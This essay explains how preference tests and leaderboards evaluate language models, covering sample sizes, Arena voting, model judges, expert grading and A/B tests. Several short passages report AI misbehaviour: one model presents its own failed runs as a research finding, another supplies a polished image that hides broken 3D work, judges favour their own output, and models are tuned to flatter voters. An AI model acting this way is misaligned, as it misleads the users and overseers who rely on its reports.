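A result of 85 ± 3 percent implies a sample size of 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.03², or about 540, and 71 ± 4 percent implies about 490. OpenAI rounded the margins, so the true sample sizes could be anywhere from about 400 to 800. If labelers had judged all 3,196 test prompts independently, the margin around 85 percent would have been only 1.2 points.

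The formulas assume that each comparison is independent of the others. But a customer who sends two prompts often wants similar things from both, and a labeler who likes long answers likes them every time. Suppose that m comparisons share each customer or labeler, and that the results of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Then n comparisons are worth only:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

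Here is what that does to 500 comparisons with a win rate of 85 percent. The correlations are invented for illustration:

| What the comparisons share | m | ρ | Effective number | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | – | 500 | 3.1 points |
| A customer, as in OpenAI's test set | 1.81 | 0.2 | 430 | 3.4 points |
| A customer, as in the reward model's validation set | 28 | 0.2 | 78 | 7.9 points |
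| A labeler, with 20 labelers in all | 25 | 0.05 | 227 | 4.6 points |

In this respect, OpenAI's test set was a better choice than its validation set, which had far more prompts per customer and would have given a much less certain result. Similarly, on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

Adding prompts does not make up for having too few labelers. With 20 labelers and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of judgments cannot exceed 20 / 0.05 = 400, however many prompts they judge. A developer who ignores this limit will report ever narrower margins of error around a figure that is no longer getting more accurate. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same problem with AI judges. In safety and political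 ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small, mainly because they left out differences between judges. With data from Chatbot Arena, the usual confidence intervals contained the right answer less often as the number of items grew.

It therefore helps to divide the samples among more annotators. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes tests of 800 samples, each test divided among about 65 annotators, or roughly 12 samples per annotator. If judgments by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05, the 800 samples are equivalent to about 510 independent comparisons. Divided among 20 annotators, they would be equivalent to about 270.

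Judging several responses to the same prompt is usually less useful than adding prompts. Let V be the variance in a model's win rate from prompt to prompt, and W the average variance among responses to a single prompt. With N judgements in total and K per prompt, the variance of the overall win rate is (KV + W) / N, which is smallest when K is 1. Repeated judgements are still useful when prompts are scarce or the developer wants to measure disagreement.

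Finally, the number needed depends on the size of the difference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many comparisons give an 80 percent chance of detecting that one model is better than another, using a one-sided test at the 5 percent level:

| How often judges really prefer the better model | Decisive comparisons needed | Prompts needed if 61% are informative | Prompts needed if 45% are informative |
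|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Five hundred comparisons were more than enough to show that labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but they would not reliably separate two versions of InstructGPT that differed slightly. When both versions answer the same prompts, the developer can gain some precision by comparing them prompt by prompt instead of comparing their overall averages. Miller calls this improvement "free", because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

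### What a win rate leaves out

A model can have a high win rate and still give poor responses. InstructGPT's evasive answer about the cannonball could beat GPT-3's claim that pumpkins are magnetic, though neither would help the user much. Ratings from 1 to 7 give some idea of absolute quality, but they depend on how each labeler uses the scale. Counts of specific errors are easier to interpret, which is one reason OpenAI also ran separate tests of truthfulness and toxicity.

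The average can hide a failure on less common tasks. Classification made up 3.5 percent of customers' prompts in the reward model's data. If InstructGPT's win rate on such prompts fell from 85 to 30 percent, its overall win rate would fall by only 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. A test with 500 prompts would contain about 18 classification tasks, too few to measure the win rate on them precisely. A developer who cares about a rare task has to collect extra prompts for it and report the result separately.

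An overall figure of 85 percent also does not show whether labelers split 85 to 15 on every prompt or unanimously preferred GPT-3 on 15 percent of them. Having two labelers judge some of the same prompts would help distinguish these cases. In the second case, the developer should look for what the prompts where GPT-3 won have in common.

### A checklist for designing the test

- Write down the main measure, the smallest difference that matters and the rules for excluding judgements before anyone sees the results. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the researchers excluded 151 of 972 judgements for reasons such as failed attention checks. In an evenly split test of 1,000, dropping 150 of one model's losses would raise its win rate from 50 to 59 percent.
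- Hold out whole customers, not just individual prompts, and limit how many prompts each one supplies.
- Give the rival a fair chance. Include prompts written for it, put real effort into its instructions, and choose sampling settings that suit each model. For the sample responses in its paper, OpenAI used a lower temperature (less randomness) for GPT-3 because it writes poorly at high ones.
- Compare two or three models directly. For a larger group, choose a middling rival. Don-Yehiya and colleagues could already identify the least informative rivals from ten prompts.
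- Recruit labelers who produced no training data, with at least some from a different supplier. Ask a sample of customers to judge responses to their own prompts.
- Hide the models' names and randomize the order of the responses.
- Let labelers declare ties, and report how the win rate counts them. With 60 wins, 20 ties and 20 losses, it is 60 percent if only wins count, 70 percent if each tie counts as half a win (the rule in *Command A*) and 75 percent if ties are left out.
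- Choose between versions of a model on one set of prompts and report the win rate on another.
- Use many labelers, and allow for shared customers and labelers when calculating the margin of error.
- Test the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes comparing a model with itself, where there is no real difference to find, and adding cases with a known difference. In a preference test, two sets of responses from the same model should split evenly. With 400 independent comparisons, a result outside 45 to 55 percent would suggest a fault in the procedure.
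- To claim that two groups of labelers or two models are equivalent, set a limit in advance, such as 5 points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within it. The lack of a significant difference is not enough.
- Publish the number of prompts, customers and labelers, and give ratings, error counts and results for each type of task alongside the win rate.

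## Preference comparisons in use today

To test InstructGPT, OpenAI had hired labelers judge responses to customers' prompts. Developers now compare models by preference in four main ways, which differ in who judges, on which tasks and with what knowledge:

| Check | Who judges | Whose tasks | What the judge knows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public voting | Visitors to a website | The voter's own | What they wanted, but often not the right answer | Style wins votes, and developers can tune models to voters |
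| Model judge | A language model | Usually a fixed set | Many facts, but little about the user | It favours long answers, a position on the page and its own writing |
| Expert comparison | People in the profession | Tasks taken from real work | What good work in the field looks like | Better than a rival's work can still mean unusable |
| A/B test | Users of the product | The user's own | How the response seemed at the time | People may like what does not help them |

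### Public voting

Arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. In the paper *Chatbot Arena*, the site's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric".

The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one score per model instead of one per response. A win against a strong opponent therefore raises a model's score more than a win against a weak one. The site then converts the scores to the scale that chess players use, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

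chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points wins 64 percent of the votes between them, and one that leads by 20 points wins 53 percent. Models near the top of the list can be several places apart even when voters choose the higher-ranked one only slightly more than half the time.

Voters reward presentation as well as content, as the audit by Movva and colleagues found. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, tried to separate the two by adding style to the regression:

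log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + sum of (weight × difference in each style feature)

The features were length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The corrected score estimates how a model would do against an opponent with the same formatting. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added the number of emojis and how positive or negative the response sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for loading time.

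Correcting votes for the effect of formatting can go too far. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, so a model that uses one deserves some credit. Removing the effect of bold text also doesn't help voters notice false claims.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from about two million votes on 243 models. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

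The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to show how much luck can raise the best of several scores. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the gap was ordinary noise, which is correct, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from noise. If the margin is 22 points, the standard error is about 11, and the best of 27 identical copies of a model will score about 22 points too high on average.

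The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent figures from their simulations: a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the gain in such a simulation depends on how much the researchers assume the versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrive. If the site weights old and new votes equally, another 3,000 votes would halve the gain.

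However, new votes remove only the effect of luck. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model that did differ, and these scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If voters really prefer the first version, its lead will last. The Decoder reported that LMArena's operators consider this a benefit of private testing, because it helps developers find out what millions of people prefer. It is a benefit only to the extent that voters' choices match what users need. Choosing the highest-scoring version is best-of-N selection with voters in place of the reward model, and it can exploit voters' mistakes just as best-of-N selection can exploit the reward model's.

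An experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the version Meta released to the public lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was a customized model "to optimize for human preference". The rating fairly reflected voters' opinions of that version but did not apply to the public one.

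Another dispute is over who gets the data. A company whose models appear in more votes sees more of the prompts that voters write, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent. LMArena accused them of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9 percent of the total, compared with the 8.8 percent it attributed to the paper. Most of that difference arises because the 8.8 percent figure covers only fully open-source models. The paper separately counts models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training is not, and the two groups together come to 38.6 percent.

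Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. The site kept its rule of publishing scores only for publicly available models. Instead, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. By April 2026, it also required developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested was identical to the one they would release, and to release it within two weeks of the score. These rules address cases like Llama 4's, but a developer can still release the version that voters liked best.

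### Model judges

Model judges cost far less than people and, in the AlpacaFarm experiments, agreed with crowdworkers' majority choice about as often as another crowdworker did.

Agreement looks much better when whole models are compared. Rankings from ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with a model judge, have a 98.6 percent correlation with Chatbot Arena's, according to Singh and colleagues. A judge that often errs on single prompts can still rank models correctly because random errors cancel out over many prompts. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60 percent of prompts, and the judge picks the response that people prefer 70 percent of the time, whichever model wrote it. The judge will then choose A on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54 percent of prompts, which puts the models in the right order but understates the gap between them.

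Errors that favour one kind of response do not cancel out. Showing each pair in both orders corrects for a judge's preference for the first response, but length needs a statistical correction like the one for public votes. Suppose a model wins 60 percent of comparisons with longer answers than its rival's, and the regression attributes 0.3 of its log-odds to the extra length. A 60 percent win rate is a log-odds of 0.41, and subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.11. The length-corrected win rate is therefore about 53 percent, so most of the apparent lead came from length.

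The length correction has the same weakness as before. If a response is longer because it includes a warning the user needed, the model loses credit for including it.

Even if a score correlates highly with human rankings, it can rise without a real improvement in the model. Singh and colleagues trained models on instruction data mixed with varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data. Increasing the Arena share from zero to 70 percent raised the win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but improved performance on other tasks little. LMArena objected that this result is not evidence about human votes, since a model did the judging. The objection is fair, but the use of a model judge makes the result more worrying for developers who rely on such judges.

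A judge's preference for its own writing is harder to correct. A model that rates its own answers highly may have written good answers, so researchers need an independent measure of quality to identify bias. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) had such a measure because Epoch AI, a research group, had graded the work by hand. The models preferred their own output to better human work.

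Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability does not reduce this bias and can make it worse. Hiding who wrote each text is a sensible precaution, but a model may still favour text that resembles its own. A developer can also use a judge from another company and have people check a sample of its verdicts, especially when comparing a model with a person.

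### Expert comparisons of finished work

Most voters could not say whether a legal brief or an engineering drawing is good enough to use. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to get judgements from people who can. Professionals averaging 14 years of experience supplied tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Other professionals then compared a model's finished work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and an automated grader, but anyone who uses the grader is again relying on a model judge.

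In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best models were approaching the experts' quality, and that models did better when given more context and more time to reason. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reported that by early 2026 GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 was probably ahead of them. It argued that the benchmark could not fully reflect real work, because the economic effects of AI were still muted. The muted effects support this argument but don't settle it, since businesses take time to adopt even a tool that works.

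A better reason for caution is that a win rate doesn't measure how badly a model loses. A model that wins half its comparisons with experts is preferred as often as they are, but it might still produce something unusable on one task in five, which an expert would almost never do.

The Remote Labor Index sets a stricter test, using whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. People compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate, by the definition that Human Progress reprints, is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good. The best rate was 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports July 2026 rates of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1 percent for Claude Fable 5. These models are newer than GPT-5.2, so the gap between 16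 percent and parity must come from the tasks and the standard of judgement.

Judgments also depend on how much of the work the judge inspects. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have overrated the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a model judge that opens both sets of files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The organization concluded that human judges are still necessary.

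#### Grading against a standard

Epoch instead asked whether it would accept a model's work if an employee had done it. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

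In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not put the models 65 percent of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

The grading also shows what went wrong. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 put too much into a chart for it to be clear. A blind comparison would have recorded each of these mistakes as a loss at most, without showing whether the problem was judgement or layout.

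Eleven tasks from one employer are a narrow sample, and Epoch set the required standard itself. But other employers can repeat the test with their own tasks, and the results can change how they work. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### A/B tests on live users

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the new or the current model, so any difference between the groups beyond chance is an effect of the model. This is stronger evidence of cause than a leaderboard can provide, but it covers only what the company records. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use.

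These measures track short-term liking and activity, and they can be ambiguous. Someone who sends five more messages may be enjoying the conversation or trying to get an answer the first response should have contained. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is less informative because it may only reward agreement. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

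Small tests can also miss rare harms. If a serious bad outcome affected 1 user in 1,000 with the old model and 2 in 1,000 with the new one, the average rating would hardly change. A company would need about 23,500 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, even if it recorded every case.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better while they had an AI assistant. When they lost access to it after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. An A/B test that ended before the assistant was removed would have recorded only the improvement.

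The trials compared having an assistant with not having one, so they do not show whether a different model would do less harm. They were also short, so the researchers can only warn that the effects might accumulate with daily use. But the design is easy to adapt. A company could give two groups different models for several weeks, then have both solve problems without help. For personal advice, it could ask users months later whether they followed the advice and whether they regretted it. Total use of the product would be a poor substitute for these measures, since people who have become less able to work alone may use it more.

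### Two rankings of the same pair

In November 2026, two organizations published tests of professional work that included both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reported that Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and Astra 65 percent on Epoch's hand-graded tasks. The research firm SemiAnalysis ranked Astra first on its GDPx benchmark (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

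The difference in tasks is one likely reason. Epoch's tasks are few and often open-ended, and some depend on taste or on knowing which result matters. GDPx has 206 tasks from 14 specialized suppliers, in eleven fields where SemiAnalysis expects the best models to have the most impact, such as chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. A model that excels at hard technical problems but is poor at deciding what to include in a chart could top one list and rank low on the other.

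An overall ranking can also hide the result a particular buyer needs. Kan and colleagues describe Astra as bad at software engineering, even though it came first overall. Suppose one model leads another by 5 points in each of ten fields and trails by 20 in the eleventh. Its average lead is (10 × 5 − 20) / 11, or about 2.7 points, but a buyer who needs a model for the eleventh field should choose the other one.

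Epoch's results also depend on the method of measurement. Fable 5.2 and Astra scored about the same on the index Epoch calculates from many benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart when Epoch graded their work by hand. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to mark, so they leave out much of what the hand grading covered.

### Which check suits which claim

- **People like the model's responses.** Use public votes or an A/B test, and report the results with and without a correction for style. A large change after the correction suggests that presentation accounts for much of the preference.
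- **The new version is better than the last one.** A model judge is cheap enough to run every day on the same prompts. Use people for the final decision, particularly if the judge and the new version come from the same company or trained on similar data.
- **The model does what users meant.** Ask the people who wrote the prompts, since nobody else knows what they wanted, and have independent labelers check the same responses for flattery and false claims.
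- **The model can do a professional's work.** Have experts in that field compare finished work blind, then ask separately whether they would accept it. Publish both figures for each type of task.
- **The answers are correct.** Use an answer key, a program or a careful check of sources wherever one exists. A preference is a poor substitute, even an expert's.
- **People are better off for using the model.** Only a randomized test with a later outcome, such as unaided skill or regret about a decision, measures this directly.
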